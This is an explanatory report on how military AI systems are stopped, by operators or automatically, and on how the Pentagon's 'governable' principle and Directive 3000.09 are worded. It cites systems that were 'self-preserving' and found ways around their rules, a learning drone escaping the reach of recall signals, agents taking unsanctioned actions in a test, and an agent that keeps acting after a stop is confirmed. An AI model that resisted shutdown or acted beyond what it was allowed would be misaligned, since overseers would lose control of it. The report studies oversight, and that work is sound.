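# Human versus Automated Disengagement of Military AI Systems

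## What it means to stop a military AI system, and who or what can do it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sort surveillance images, plan supply runs, steer drones and, in some weapons, select targets. Any of these systems can go wrong once it is in service. An image classifier can mistake a bus for an armoured vehicle, a drone can stray outside its assigned area, and two opposing systems can react to each other and cause an escalation that neither commander wanted. A person then has to order the system to stop, or software has to stop it without waiting for an order.

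Official texts do not always specify whether a person or software should stop a military AI system. The 2019 *AI Principles* of the Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, refer to "human or automated disengagement or deactivation". The wording that the Pentagon adopted a few months later leaves out who or what does the stopping. The choice matters because people and software fail in different ways. An operator can be slow, distracted or out of radio contact, while software can react within milliseconds to a fault that does not exist or that an enemy has staged. Much of the evidence on how automatic stops perform comes from landmines, space rockets and fighter aircraft, which already carry them, mostly without any AI.

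### Disengagement, deactivation and what comes after

Disengaging a system means ending one action, or handing that action back to a person, while the system may stay switched on. Deactivating it means switching off the whole system or one of its functions. For example, an air-defence battery disengages when it breaks off an attack on a misidentified aircraft, while a crew that turns off the battery's automatic firing mode deactivates a function.

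The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs American weapons with autonomous functions, covers both disengagement and deactivation. A weapon must disengage, by terminating the engagement or obtaining further input from an operator, if it cannot complete the engagement within the time and area its commander intended. The directive also requires that trained operators have clear procedures to "activate and deactivate system functions".

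Neither word specifies what the system does next. The condition it enters after a stop is called its safe state, which might mean idling, flying home, landing or destroying itself. Despite the name, a safe state can be dangerous. A drone may land among enemy troops, and a disengagement that returns control to a person is safe only if that person is ready to take over.

Air France Flight 447 is the standard warning about handing control from an automated system to people. In June 2009 its airspeed sensors froze over the Atlantic and the autopilot disengaged. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recounts that the pilots took eleven seconds to realize they had lost their airspeed readings. The aircraft was still flying normally and there was no emergency, but the pilots made a series of errors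 and stalled it, and all 228 people on board died. Handing over control takes time and can lead to errors. ISO's technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) lists the process and cost of control transfer among its subjects.

The Defense Innovation Board noted that the Pentagon might already use non-AI systems that nobody can turn off or call back after a certain point, and worried that a stricter rule for AI would constrain the department.

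### Three possible triggers

The most familiar trigger for stopping a military AI system is an operator's command. How useful this is depends on how the operator and the system share the work, and Scharre distinguishes three arrangements. A semi-autonomous system pauses after each task and waits for approval, so the operator can stop it by withholding approval. A supervised autonomous system continues unless the operator intervenes. A fully autonomous system runs where the operator can neither watch it nor correct it in time, so the operator cannot stop it before the task is over.

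On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Operators had directed the drone towards the station, and its onboard AI then selected the specific target, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026). Once a weapon selects the final target itself, the only control a person has left is to stop it. According to the article, the degree of human control depends partly on whether an operator can intervene before the engagement.

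A system's own checks can also trigger a stop. A drone can compare its position with a permitted boundary and turn back, and a targeting program can hold fire when its confidence in an identification drops below a set level. The Defense Innovation Board wanted AI systems to be able to detect when they had moved outside their intended domain of use, and considered either a halt or a "reach-back" to a human operator for guidance a reasonable response.

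Finally, a supervisory process can stop the system. This is separate software, on board or remote, that monitors the system as it runs. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes one. A barrier certificate is a mathematical condition that keeps a system inside a safe region as long as it holds. A certificate produced by machine learning may be wrong, so the monitor accumulates evidence against it while the system runs and can trigger a predefined intervention once that evidence crosses a threshold. Because the supervisor is separate software, it need not share the main system's bugs, although both may still depend on the same sensors.

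When a stop is automatic, people still choose the threshold. The Defense Innovation Board compared such stops to stock-market circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices hit levels that regulators set in advance. With the barrier monitor, designers fix the tolerable rate of false alarms beforehand. If they fix it at 1%, the evidence against the certificate has to reach roughly 100 to 1 by the end of the run. They can also set the bar higher or lower early in the run, balancing the risk of needless alarms against prompt detection. Automation moves the human decision from the moment of crisis to the design stage, when the designer has far more time than the operator would have had but knows far less about the case at hand.

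### The time budget

A stop has to arrive before the harm does. The time budget is the interval between the first detectable sign of misbehaviour and the harm that follows, and four steps must fit inside it:

detection + communication + decision + action < time budget

Detection lasts until the operator or the monitoring software notices a sign that the system may need to be stopped. Communication is the time the alarm takes to reach whoever decides and the command takes to reach the system. Decision is the time spent judging whether to stop, and action is the time the system takes to comply. The Pentagon's directive defines a supervised autonomous weapon as one whose operators can terminate engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

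Air-defence crews work with margins of seconds, as the following example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a battery mistakenly fires at a friendly aircraft, and the missile travels at 700 metres per second. If the aircraft's own movement is ignored, the missile takes about 21 seconds to reach it from 15 km away and about 7 seconds from 5 km. Suppose also that the operator takes 3 seconds to notice the error, the messages take 2, the decision takes 5, and the missile takes 3 to receive a destruct command and break up. These steps total 13 seconds, so the operator's stop works with 8 seconds to spare at 15 km but comes 6 seconds too late at 5 km. It works only if the aircraft is more than 9.1 km away. Training the operator to decide faster would not save the aircraft at 5 km, because the other steps alone take 8 seconds. An automatic stop that took one second in total would work down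 to 700 metres.

A person may have the power to stop a system but too little time to use it. Scharre writes that giving someone the wheel of a self-driving car at highway speed in dense traffic is "merely the illusion of control", particularly if that person is not paying attention. In *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, an interview in Harvard International Review, he explains why militaries accept such arrangements. Systems that shoot down rockets aimed at a vehicle or a base would launch their interceptors too late if a person had to observe the threat, decide and press a button. The machine therefore fires on its own, and the person can only stop it, in a period already too short for firing by hand. Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* quotes Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, on the general problem: "communications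 and processing speed tilt the equation against human decision making."

One response is to lengthen the time budget by law. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), urges Congress to require at least five seconds for a human to decide before any autonomous lethal engagement. If the weapon displayed its intended target throughout those five seconds, the operator in the 5 km example would have about 12 seconds instead of 7, which is still a second short. The proposal also lets operational commanders waive the requirement and exempts time-critical defence, so it would not apply in many of the cases where the budget is tightest.

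Many military software systems operate more slowly. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece, defines loss of operational control by the same kind of deadline: accountable people can no longer prevent, interrupt or contain an AI system's unauthorised actions within the time the mission requires. The piece cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which AI agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. After detecting unusual data transfers, the institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. It found no resulting real-world harm, so an hour was fast enough in that case. The piece also describes a hypothetical logistics system whose main screen acknowledges an order to stop while a delegated software agent goes on redirecting shipments. The action step in the inequality ends when the behaviour ends,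 which may be after a screen confirms the stop.

### False stops and missed stops

Software can usually stop a system faster than a human can. It is harder to say which is more reliable, because a stopping mechanism can either halt a system that was behaving properly (a false stop) or leave a misbehaving system running (a missed stop).

When faults are rare, even a good detector can cause more false stops than justified ones. Suppose a system misbehaves on 1 mission in 1,000, and a monitor catches 99% of those missions while raising a false alarm on 1% of the sound ones. Over 100,000 missions, 100 go wrong and the monitor flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 sound missions, so only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are real. If the system misbehaved on 1 mission in 100 instead, half the alarms would be real.

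It does not follow that one should ignore an alarm with a 91% chance of being false. That depends on what each mistake costs. Let F be the cost of a false stop, M the cost of a missed one, and p the probability, given the alarm, that the system really is misbehaving. Stopping risks F with probability 1 − p. Letting the system run risks M with probability p. Stopping is the cheaper choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

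stop if p > F / (F + M)

If a missed stop is 20 times as bad as a false one, the threshold for stopping is a 1/21, or 4.8%, chance that the alarm is real, so an alarm with a 9% chance of being real justifies a stop. If a missed stop is only 5 times as bad, the threshold is 1/6, or 16.7%, and the same alarm does not justify a stop. Stopping and continuing are equally good when a missed stop is about 10 times as bad as a false one, because there are about 10 false alarms for each real one.

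F can be large. A ship whose defences shut down by mistake during a missile attack may be lost with its crew. Under the Pentagon's directive, minimising failure "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". When F equals M, a stop makes sense only if the alarm is more likely to be true than false.

The rule also assumes that every justified stop comes in time to prevent all of M. If half come too late, a justified stop prevents only half of M on average. With M at 20 times F, the threshold then rises from 4.8% to 9.1%, so the 9% alarm is no longer worth acting on, though only by a small margin.

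Recent measurements on robots suggest that this is a practical problem. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluates monitors for robots that run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and written instructions into movement. On one model the monitor caught 87.9% of failures but raised false alarms on 7.25% of sound runs. The break-even rate, above which its interventions do more harm than good, was 1.01%. On a second model the false-alarm rate was 7.04% and the break-even rate 0.45%. Part of the trouble was that the monitor flagged real failures at step 133 of the run on average, when much of the effort had already gone. These break-even rates depend on the effort of completing a robot's task, with no lives at stake, so they do not carry over to weapons. The method does carry over, because a tolerable false-alarm rate has to be worked out from the consequences of errors, and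 a designer who picks a round number like 5% may be far off.

The same monitor can serve two purposes at two settings. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a monitor that replays the recorded actions of a software agent that writes code and raises an alarm when it detects certain patterns of unproductive repetition. At a strict threshold it gave no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of failures. At a looser one it caught 85.2%, and 86.4% of its alarms were real. The paper recommends the strict setting for automatic intervention and the loose one for alerting a person. This fits the cost rule, because an unnecessary alert takes up only some of an operator's attention, so its F is small. The 86.4% figure needs some caution, though, because the paper reports an improvement of only 1.02 times over its baseline on that agent, which suggests that most of the recorded runs failed anyway.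 A monitor that is precise on such data would be much less precise on a fleet where one mission in a thousand goes wrong.

### Letting either one stop the system

One compromise is to let either the operator or the software stop the system. Suppose the operator misses 20% of real misbehaviour, the software misses 5%, and their errors are independent. Both would then miss the same misbehaviour in 1% of cases (20% of 5%). However, the pair would make more false stops than either alone. If each would wrongly stop 1% of sound missions, together they would stop 1.99%.

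Whether the trade-off is worthwhile again depends on F and M. Over 100,000 missions with 100 real faults, the software alone would miss 5 and the pair would miss 1. Adding the operator therefore prevents 4 missed stops but causes 989 extra false ones, which is worthwhile only if a missed stop is at least about 250 times as bad as a false one. That ratio would be much lower if the operator wrongly stopped far fewer missions. Adding the software to an operator working alone prevents 19 missed stops and also causes 989 extra false ones, so it is worthwhile if a missed stop is at least about 52 times as bad.

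The independence assumption is weak. Scharre points out that a software flaw in one system is likely to recur in every identical system, so two copies of the same program tend to miss the same things. An operator who relies on the same radar picture as the software may also make the same mistakes. The combined rate stays at 5% if the operator misses everything the software misses, or has no time to act, as with the aircraft at 5 km.

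Requiring both to agree instead cuts false stops to 0.01% of sound missions, again if the errors are independent, but raises missed stops to 24%.

### Speed, reliability, hostile triggering and accountability

Four tests apply to any stop, whether a person or a machine triggers it. Speed is whether the stop happens in the time available. Reliability is how often the system stops when it shouldn't or fails to stop when it should, and with what consequences. The other two tests concern the enemy and who is accountable for the result. They need more explanation because the calculations so far have left them out.

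Hostile triggering means that an enemy causes the stop, either by sending the command or by creating the conditions that set it off. The Pentagon's directive lists jamming, spoofing (feeding a system false signals) and decoys among the causes of failure, and an enemy can use these to trigger an automatic stop that reacts to such failures. The base-rate example shows how serious this can be. Suppose an enemy learns to fake the warning sign and does so on 10% of missions. False alarms rise from 1% to nearly 11% of sound missions, and the share of alarms that are real drops from 9% to under 1%. The operator can then obey the alarms and lose a tenth of the missions to the enemy, or ignore them and lose the protection of the stop. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (2019) also warns that once such a system is active, an adversary's AI may treat any shutdown as a weakness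 to exploit. Human stops are vulnerable too, since an enemy can try to forge or block a command sent by radio.

Accountability means that a person can answer for stopping a system or for not stopping it. *Meaningful human command* (2023) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants effective human supervision of autonomous weapons, with timely intervention and deactivation. The Defense Innovation Board accepted that people cannot be "in the loop" all the time but insisted that they remain the responsible agents. A human stop seems to meet this requirement easily because there is an identifiable operator. But *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) considers a weapon whose operator may veto an attack and has very little time to do it, and leaves open whether that counts as control. Blaming an operator who had 7 seconds to do something that takes 13 would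 be hard to defend.

Responsibility for an automatic stop traces back to whoever set the threshold, possibly years earlier and for a different battlefield. F and M are judgements about how many lives a failed mission is worth, which somebody with authority has to make because an engineer cannot look them up. The board recommended that the Pentagon classify its uses of AI by ethical, safety and legal risk, a proposal that Brookings singled out as one of its most consequential. Such a classification would be a natural place to record those judgements.

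## How the Pentagon's principle gained and lost the words "human or automated"

The Defense Innovation Board added the words "human or automated" to its AI principles on 31 October 2019, and the Pentagon adopted a version without them on 24 February 2020. Most of the argument about the words took place in half an hour at a public meeting.

The principles go back to 2018, when about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to identify suspected militants with AI. The Pentagon needed Silicon Valley's engineers, and Defense Secretary Jim Mattis asked a board of technology executives and academics for ethical guidance, according to *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (Klare, 2019). The board, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, took fifteen months and cut 25 candidate principles to five: military AI should be responsible,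 equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" covers stopping a system that misbehaves.

### Three versions of one sentence

| | Board's draft, October 2019 | Board's final text, 31 October 2019 | Pentagon's text, 24 February 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | "DoD AI systems should be designed and engineered" | unchanged | "The Department will design and engineer AI capabilities" |
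| What to detect and avoid | "unintended harm or disruption" | unchanged | "unintended consequences" |
| The stop | "disengage or deactivate deployed systems" | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation of deployed systems" | "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems" |
| What calls for a stop | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | unchanged | "unintended behavior" |

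Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board Lays Out 5 Key Principles for Ethical AI* (2019) and FedScoop's *Defense Innovation Board debuts AI ethics principles for defense* reported on the meeting but printed the draft, so some readers probably saw a sentence that the board had just changed.

Taken literally, the draft required the AI to stop itself. It said that "DoD AI systems" had to be able to detect trouble and to disengage or deactivate, and it did not mention a person who could turn them off. Breaking Defense, a trade news site, read the draft as a call for AI that diagnoses its own faults and deactivates whatever causes them, which it thought was beyond existing technology. Milo Medin, a board member and Google vice president, told reporters that the draft had also allowed for a human to stop the system. The board may well have meant that, but readers have to infer it.

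### The argument over the off switch

The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) show a thirty-minute slot for the presentation, debate and vote on the AI principles. The minutes list seven members who debated the "off switch question" and report that technical difficulties made the discussion challenging. One of them, the computer theorist Danny Hillis, had joined by phone.

According to Defense Daily (2019), Hillis asked for an explicit principle that all the department's AI systems should allow "deactivation by a human if it's required". He based this on systems he had built himself, which he said developed behaviour that their designers found hard to predict, some of it "kind of self-preserving". Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check* also quotes him saying that they found "very tricky ways around the rules" he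 tried to impose. If Hillis was right, the draft should not have left the stop to the system itself, because a system that gets around its designer's rules may also get around a rule to switch itself off.

Schmidt then proposed that either a human or an automatic system could do the deactivating, and the others agreed. According to Brookings, Hillis's version seems to have failed over whether AI weapons would have to be slow enough for people to intervene, which in many cases would defeat their purpose. The amended principles passed unanimously, according to the Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Board Recommends AI Ethical Guidelines* (2019).

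Hillis got less than he had asked for, because the "or" in the amendment means that a system nobody can switch off by hand still complies if it has some automatic stop.

Medin explained afterwards that an automatic stop could work without AI. Ordinary if-then software could watch the less predictable system, or a hardware cut-out could make certain actions physically impossible. Breaking Defense gives the example of the interrupter gear on early fighter planes, which kept the machine gun from firing when a propeller blade was in the way. Medin's software monitor is a supervisory process whose own behaviour is easy to predict, which meets part of Hillis's worry. However, a simple rule can only block what somebody thought of in advance. The designers of interrupter gear had one thing to protect and always knew where it was, but Hillis was worried about behaviour that designers fail to foresee.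 Medin expected cyber operations to pose the most complex questions, because the department cannot limit their scope as it can in the physical world and the systems may be interlinked.

### What the amendment was for

Accounts of the meeting differ on whether the amendment was meant to secure a human off switch or to admit automatic ones.

- **A human switch.** VentureBeat's *Defense Innovation Board unveils AI ethics principles for the Pentagon* quotes the new wording as "human disengagement", with no mention of automation, and reports that Hillis wanted a switch for a person to press.
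- **Either kind.** FedScoop writes that humans or automatic functions should be able to deactivate a system. CSET's *Ethical AI Standards for DoD Unveiled at Georgetown* has "humans or automatic processes". Federal News Network attributes the wish for both triggers to Hillis himself.
- **An automatic switch, where speed demands it.** Brookings concludes that there had to be an off switch but that it might have to work without human intervention.
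- **A compromise.** Navy Times describes a dispute over whether to require a way for humans to stop a system, which the words "human or automated" settled.

Defense Daily's account probably explains most of the disagreement. Hillis and Schmidt had different aims, and the amended sentence served both. VentureBeat's version is close to what Hillis asked for, and Brookings' is close to Schmidt's reason for proposing an alternative. The poor phone connection may have added to the confusion.

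Michael McQuade, the Carnegie Mellon research chief who led the project, told reporters that the principle was neutral on whether a human, a conventional program or an AI turned the system off. The important thing, he said, was to detect unintended behaviour and deactivate the system. Schmidt was more cautious than his amendment suggests. At the meeting, he spoke of a line that should not be crossed because it would violate "human control, human responsibility". The two positions are compatible if people keep authority over a system that stops automatically, but the amended sentence does not include that condition.

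Requiring automated disengagement can be as cautious as requiring human disengagement, and is not a concession to the military, because operators cannot stop a system they cannot reach. The Arms Control Association, which publishes Klare's article, had asked the board for human control over all weapons and also for the automatic deactivation of autonomous systems that lose contact with their operators.

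### The board's reasons

In footnote 85 of the supporting document to its principles, the Defense Innovation Board explained why it did not demand an off switch that always works. The board worried that AI systems might behave differently from conventional ones, and mentioned a "flash crash", a sudden spiral that can occur when trading programs react to one another. It thought it worth discussing whether the Pentagon should design AI that can be "disabled completely", but did not require this because it worried about setting a stricter rule for AI than for existing systems that nobody can recall. It also called fears of AI learning to disobey commands "not unreasonable", and said this was why it had framed the principle as it did.

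The comparison with existing weapons is weaker than it looks. A crew cannot recall an artillery shell, but they know roughly what they are committing to because they set its path when they aimed the gun. Hillis objected that people using AI may not have that assurance. An unpredictable system needs an off switch more than a predictable one does, so treating the two alike leaves AI with weaker safeguards than it needs. The footnote is more persuasive for a missile whose AI only adjusts its aim in the last second or two before impact, because requiring a recall at that stage might rule out the weapon while preventing very little harm.

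For systems that stopping cannot make safe, the board said operators should understand the consequences of deploying the system to its full extent, and that the department "should not use that system" if those consequences may include unintended harm.

The board argued that automatic stops are needed because the scale, speed and cost of AI operations rule out constant human supervision. It let each system's designers choose whether a system that detects it has left its domain should ask an operator or halt. Asking helps only if the radio link works and the operator has time to answer, and halting helps only if the system has a safe state to halt in. The board considered this self-monitoring most important for high-risk uses in areas where the technology is less mature.

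According to a footnote, "harm" in this principle may include harm to the department's technical infrastructure, communications or ability to conduct operations. A false stop, such as a surveillance system shutting down needlessly and leaving a unit blind, is therefore arguably an "unintended harm or disruption" that the system is supposed to avoid. The board gave no guidance on how to weigh this harm against the harm from a system that fails to stop when it should.

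Stopping a machine that is still learning poses a further problem, which the board discussed as safe interruptibility. A reinforcement-learning system adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a reward, and an interruption can reduce that reward. Suppose an operator recalls a patrol drone each time it nears a certain village. The drone may learn to avoid the village, although patrolling it was part of the job, or to fly where the recall signal does not reach. The board said that interrupting such systems without spoiling what they learn was "no easy task", and cited research in which agents learned to behave optimally despite interruptions.

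This is the closest the document comes to addressing the self-preserving behaviour that Hillis described. It matters mainly for systems that keep learning in the field, since a model that stopped learning before deployment does not learn from interruptions. The board asked for safe interruptibility only "where appropriate", while Hillis had wanted an off switch on every system.

### Circuit breakers

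The comparison with stock-market circuit breakers comes from the board's discussion of human judgement, in a different part of its document. Leaders in a crisis need political or diplomatic ways to ease tension, which the board called off-ramps, and time to devise and communicate them. When AI systems interact with an adversary's systems at high speed, there may not be enough time. The board suggested three military counterparts to the circuit breaker: limits on the types or amounts of force a system may use, decoupling AI cyber systems from one another, and layered authorisations for various operations.

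All three contain a system or slow it down rather than switch it off, and people then have to use the time this gains. The comparison also has an important limit, because an exchange halts trading for everybody at once, but an armed force can halt only its own systems. If the adversary's systems keep going, a pause may do more harm than the escalation it was meant to prevent, unless both sides have agreed to similar limits.

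### What the Pentagon's lawyers changed

The board could only advise. "This is our proposal to them, this is not their policy," Schmidt said at the meeting, according to FedScoop. Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted the five principles the following February. The adopted wording, given in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, dropped "human or automated" and "escalatory" and restored "disengage or deactivate." Some coverage missed the change, including GovCIO's *Defense Department Officially Adopts AI Ethics Principles*, which called the list "just about identical" to the board's.

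Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, attributed most of the differences to lawyers who wanted language appropriate for the department. Navy Times reports that he said the final text kept "the spirit and intent" of the recommendations. In PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*, he paraphrases the principle as "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" a system, without saying who would do it.

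The Pentagon's new wording still provides for what McQuade intended, which was some method of detecting and stopping a misbehaving system. But Hillis intended a human stop, and the new wording dropped the word "human".

Shanahan's general explanation does not account for this particular cut. The lawyers may have become more careful because the principle became more binding. The Pentagon's version changed the board's "should" to "will", which turned a goal into a commitment. A department that promises something for all its AI has a reason to promise less. The concern in footnote 85 that a strict rule would constrain the Pentagon also fits this explanation, though there is no direct evidence that the lawyers had it in mind.

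Other changes in the same revision also affect stops. The board had made people responsible for the "development, deployment, use, and outcomes" of AI systems, but the Pentagon dropped "outcomes", the word that would cover the results of a stop that came too late. The Pentagon also replaced "robustness" with "effectiveness" in the "reliable" principle. Robustness usually means that a system copes with unfamiliar or hostile conditions, so the word had some bearing on whether an enemy could trigger a stop.

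The board's "traceable" principle required technical experts to understand the AI. The Pentagon extended this to "relevant personnel", which Shanahan presented as going further than the board. The change probably helps with human disengagement, because an operator with authority to stop a system would presumably count as relevant, and is more likely to stop it at the right moment if they understand how it works.

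### What the deletion changed

Changing "unintended escalatory or other behavior" to "unintended behavior" kept the scope of the rule the same, since both phrases cover every kind of unintended behaviour. But the shorter text no longer draws attention to the danger of escalation. Klare describes the governable principle as a particular concern for arms controllers because it affects whether commanders can prevent unintended escalation in a crisis, above all a nuclear one.

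Removing "human or automated" did not change which kinds of stop are acceptable, if "the ability to disengage or deactivate" in the Pentagon's text means that somebody or something must be able to do it. On this reading, the Pentagon's text, like the board's final text, requires at least one kind of stop, permits either and favours neither. For example, a targeting program might have a switch for its operator but no software that could stop it, while a drone might land by itself when it leaves its assigned area but have no means of receiving an order to stop. Each has one kind of stop and would comply with both texts, whereas a system with no stop at all would comply with neither.

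The Pentagon promises to design AI capabilities "while possessing the ability" to detect problems and to stop deployed systems, but the wording does not make clear whether the department or the AI must have that ability. Under the stricter reading, the AI must have it, so the old problem with the draft returns and the targeting program's switch is not enough. Shanahan's paraphrase suggests that the Pentagon did not mean this, but the lawyers brought back an ambiguity that the amendment had removed.

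The deletion therefore seems to have had less effect on what people may build than on what they can cite to justify it. The board's text explicitly supported both an engineer who wanted an automatic stop and a commander who wanted a manual one. Neither can now rely on the principle alone. NATO later adopted similar wording for its own principles.

Restoring "human or automated" would do little to make systems safer. Neither text requires a stop to arrive in time, so the operator in the earlier air-defence example, who needed 13 seconds and had 7, would still qualify as a human means of disengagement. Neither text limits false stops, so an automated monitor would qualify even if 91% of its alarms were false.

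### The principle since 2020

The Pentagon made its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center the focal point for carrying out the principles. Navy Times reports that Shanahan promised procurement guidance, technological safeguards, organisational controls, risk mitigation strategies and training. The list includes no rule on who or what triggers a stop. Procurement guidance would have been a sensible place for one, since a buyer can require a manual switch or a monitor before the system is built. For weapons, the 2023 directive is more specific and requires deactivation procedures.

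It is unclear whether the principle still guides the department under the AI strategy of January 2026. The Pentagon's website now labels the 2020 announcement as part of a "historical collection" that may contain outdated information. The same label appears on the department's 2019 news story about the board's vote, so it is not evidence that anyone withdrew the principles. A new strategy with other priorities would not by itself cancel the principles either.

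The department's conduct casts doubt on whether the principle still carries weight. ARI describes the department as "moving aggressively" to field AI. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits on military use of its AI models, and Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) takes this as a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards on weapons development. But that dispute was about a supplier's conditions, and the department could reject them and still keep its own rule that AI systems must have a way to be stopped.

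The principle's status matters most for software that is not a weapon. ARI argues that the urgent issue is the spread of modern AI into a wider range of military operations, and cites reports that American forces used Anthropic's Claude in the Iran war through Maven Smart System. The 2023 directive governs weapons, while the 2020 principles apply to both combat and non-combat functions. If the department has stopped applying the principles, the directive does not replace them for software that only plans operations or sorts intelligence.

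## US weapons policy and the AI models the Pentagon buys from companies

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sets a more detailed rule for American weapons than the Pentagon's 2020 principle. The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. Under the current text, the weapon performs some stops itself and its operator performs others. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version in a memorandum that also aims to prevent companies that sell AI to the military from switching it off.

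### What the 2023 directive requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, addresses stopping a weapon system in four places. The current version has no rule on lost communications, which the 2012 version covered.

| Provision | Who or what stops the weapon | When |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on time and area | The weapon, which ends the engagement or obtains an operator's input | When it cannot finish within the commander's limits |
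| Procedures to deactivate functions | A trained operator | No deadline |
| Definition of an "operator-supervised" weapon | An operator | Before "unacceptable levels of damage occur" |
| The "governable" principle, copied from 2020 | Left open | When a system shows unintended behaviour |
| Lost communications | No rule since 2023 | |

Only the clause on time and area requires the weapon to act without an operator's command. The weapon must either end the attack or request operator input. Both options begin with an automatic disengagement, because the weapon has to pause the attack until an operator responds and may not continue without a response. An enemy could exploit this by delaying the weapon until its time runs out and jamming its request for input.

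The limit on area is new. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the drafting of the 2012 policy, notes that it limited only the duration of an engagement. He concludes that the Pentagon cannot now field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

A weapon can still do great harm within its limits. Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target, to destroy radars within an area of ten square kilometres over thirty minutes. After twelve minutes it mistakes an ambulance for a radar. The clause does not stop it, because it is still within its area and time limits. The directive also mentions "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", so the commander could add a minimum confidence for identifying targets. That would help only if the software's confidence that the ambulance was a radar fell below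 the minimum.

The clause is in a list of things that testing has to demonstrate. In 2012 testing had to "ensure" them, and now it has to provide "sufficient confidence", which Scharre calls a softer requirement. Human Rights Watch (2023) also objects to the change. For stops, the new phrase is arguably more realistic, since no test programme can prove that a stop will always work. But it needs a numerical threshold, and the directive contains none. The directive leaves the Pentagon's research chief to oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", which could in principle include tolerable rates of missed and false stops.

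The rules for the weapon's interface provide for a human stop by requiring deactivation procedures, and they also require transparent feedback to operators on the system's status. Without that feedback, an operator could not tell whether deactivation had worked or whether to try something else. The deactivation clause sets no deadline, so a procedure that takes a minute would satisfy it even if the weapon does its damage in ten seconds. An operator might also be able to switch off the search for new targets but not call back a missile already in flight.

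The deadline appears only in the glossary, in the definition of an operator-supervised weapon. A weapon that does not meet this definition is still legal, but it falls into the wider class of autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon may build if three senior officials approve it before development and three approve it again before fielding. Supervised weapons skip this review if they attack only objects, such as incoming missiles, and defend bases, crewed platforms or uncrewed vehicles. The directive therefore does not require a timely human stop for every autonomous weapon, but defensive weapons that have one get quicker approval. This gives developers an incentive to be optimistic about how much their operators can do in a few seconds.

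Supervision by software does not earn the same benefit, because the directive defines an operator as "a person", which Scharre notes rules out bots controlling bots. In the earlier air-defence example, the operator's stop counts as supervision, although only an automatic stop could save the aircraft at 5 km. The rule keeps a person responsible, but it gives developers no credit for adding the automatic stop.

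### Supervision from a distance

The 2012 directive exempted a supervised weapon from senior review only if people were in the same place as the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Scharre notes that the 2023 version dropped this condition for networked defence. It also lets the Pentagon put a supervised weapon such as Aegis, the Navy's air-defence system, on an uncrewed vessel without special approval. A distant operator can still order a stop, but the order takes time to cross a network, and an enemy can jam that network.

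The 2012 directive also required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to make sure that a weapon would not pick new targets by itself if it lost communications. The rule did not require the drone to stop or fly home, and it seems to have allowed an attack on a target already selected. The 2023 version mentions degraded communications only in a list of possible causes of failure.

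Dropping the rule had a limited effect. A semi-autonomous weapon by definition attacks only targets that an operator has selected, and Scharre points out that the 2023 text clearly requires a review for any weapon with an autonomous mode. A drone designed to choose its own targets after losing its link has such a mode, so it would need senior approval unless it qualified for one of the defensive exemptions.

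The gap is more serious for supervised weapons. Suppose a battery is defending an airfield under the supervision of an operator 200 km away, and the link fails. The operator can no longer intervene, but the directive does not explicitly require the battery to cease fire. It would have to stop only when its time limit expired, or if the commander had made a working link one of its constraints. Ceasing fire could also be the wrong response, because an enemy might have cut the link just before an attack. The directive leaves it to whoever designs or commands the weapon to weigh that danger against the danger of firing unsupervised.

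Human Rights Watch criticises the Pentagon for deleting several references to "control", including a warning about losing control of a weapon to unauthorised parties. A Pentagon official told civil-society groups that the change was for technical accuracy, and that people had questioned how control differed from judgement. The deletion probably matters little for hostile triggering, since other clauses still require designers to guard against unauthorised interference and to keep checking for it after fielding. The organisation's complaint about "appropriate levels of human judgment" is stronger, because neither version of the policy defines the phrase. It therefore doesn't help decide whether seven seconds is enough time for an operator to veto a shot.

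### Who checks that the stops work

Before development, senior reviewers verify that the weapon is designed to end an engagement or obtain input when it cannot keep to its limits. Before fielding, they verify that operators have clear procedures for deactivating it. They are not required to check the automatic stop again at that stage, so they never have to confirm that it works as designed in the finished weapon. Ordinary testing under realistic conditions should reveal a failure, but adding the automatic stop to the list of fielding checks would take almost no extra work.

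The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver lifts the approval and review requirements but leaves the general policy in force, so the weapon must still have the required ways to stop it, though no senior official checks them. Scharre notes that the new wording seems to let any one of the approving officials request a waiver, whereas the old wording listed them together.

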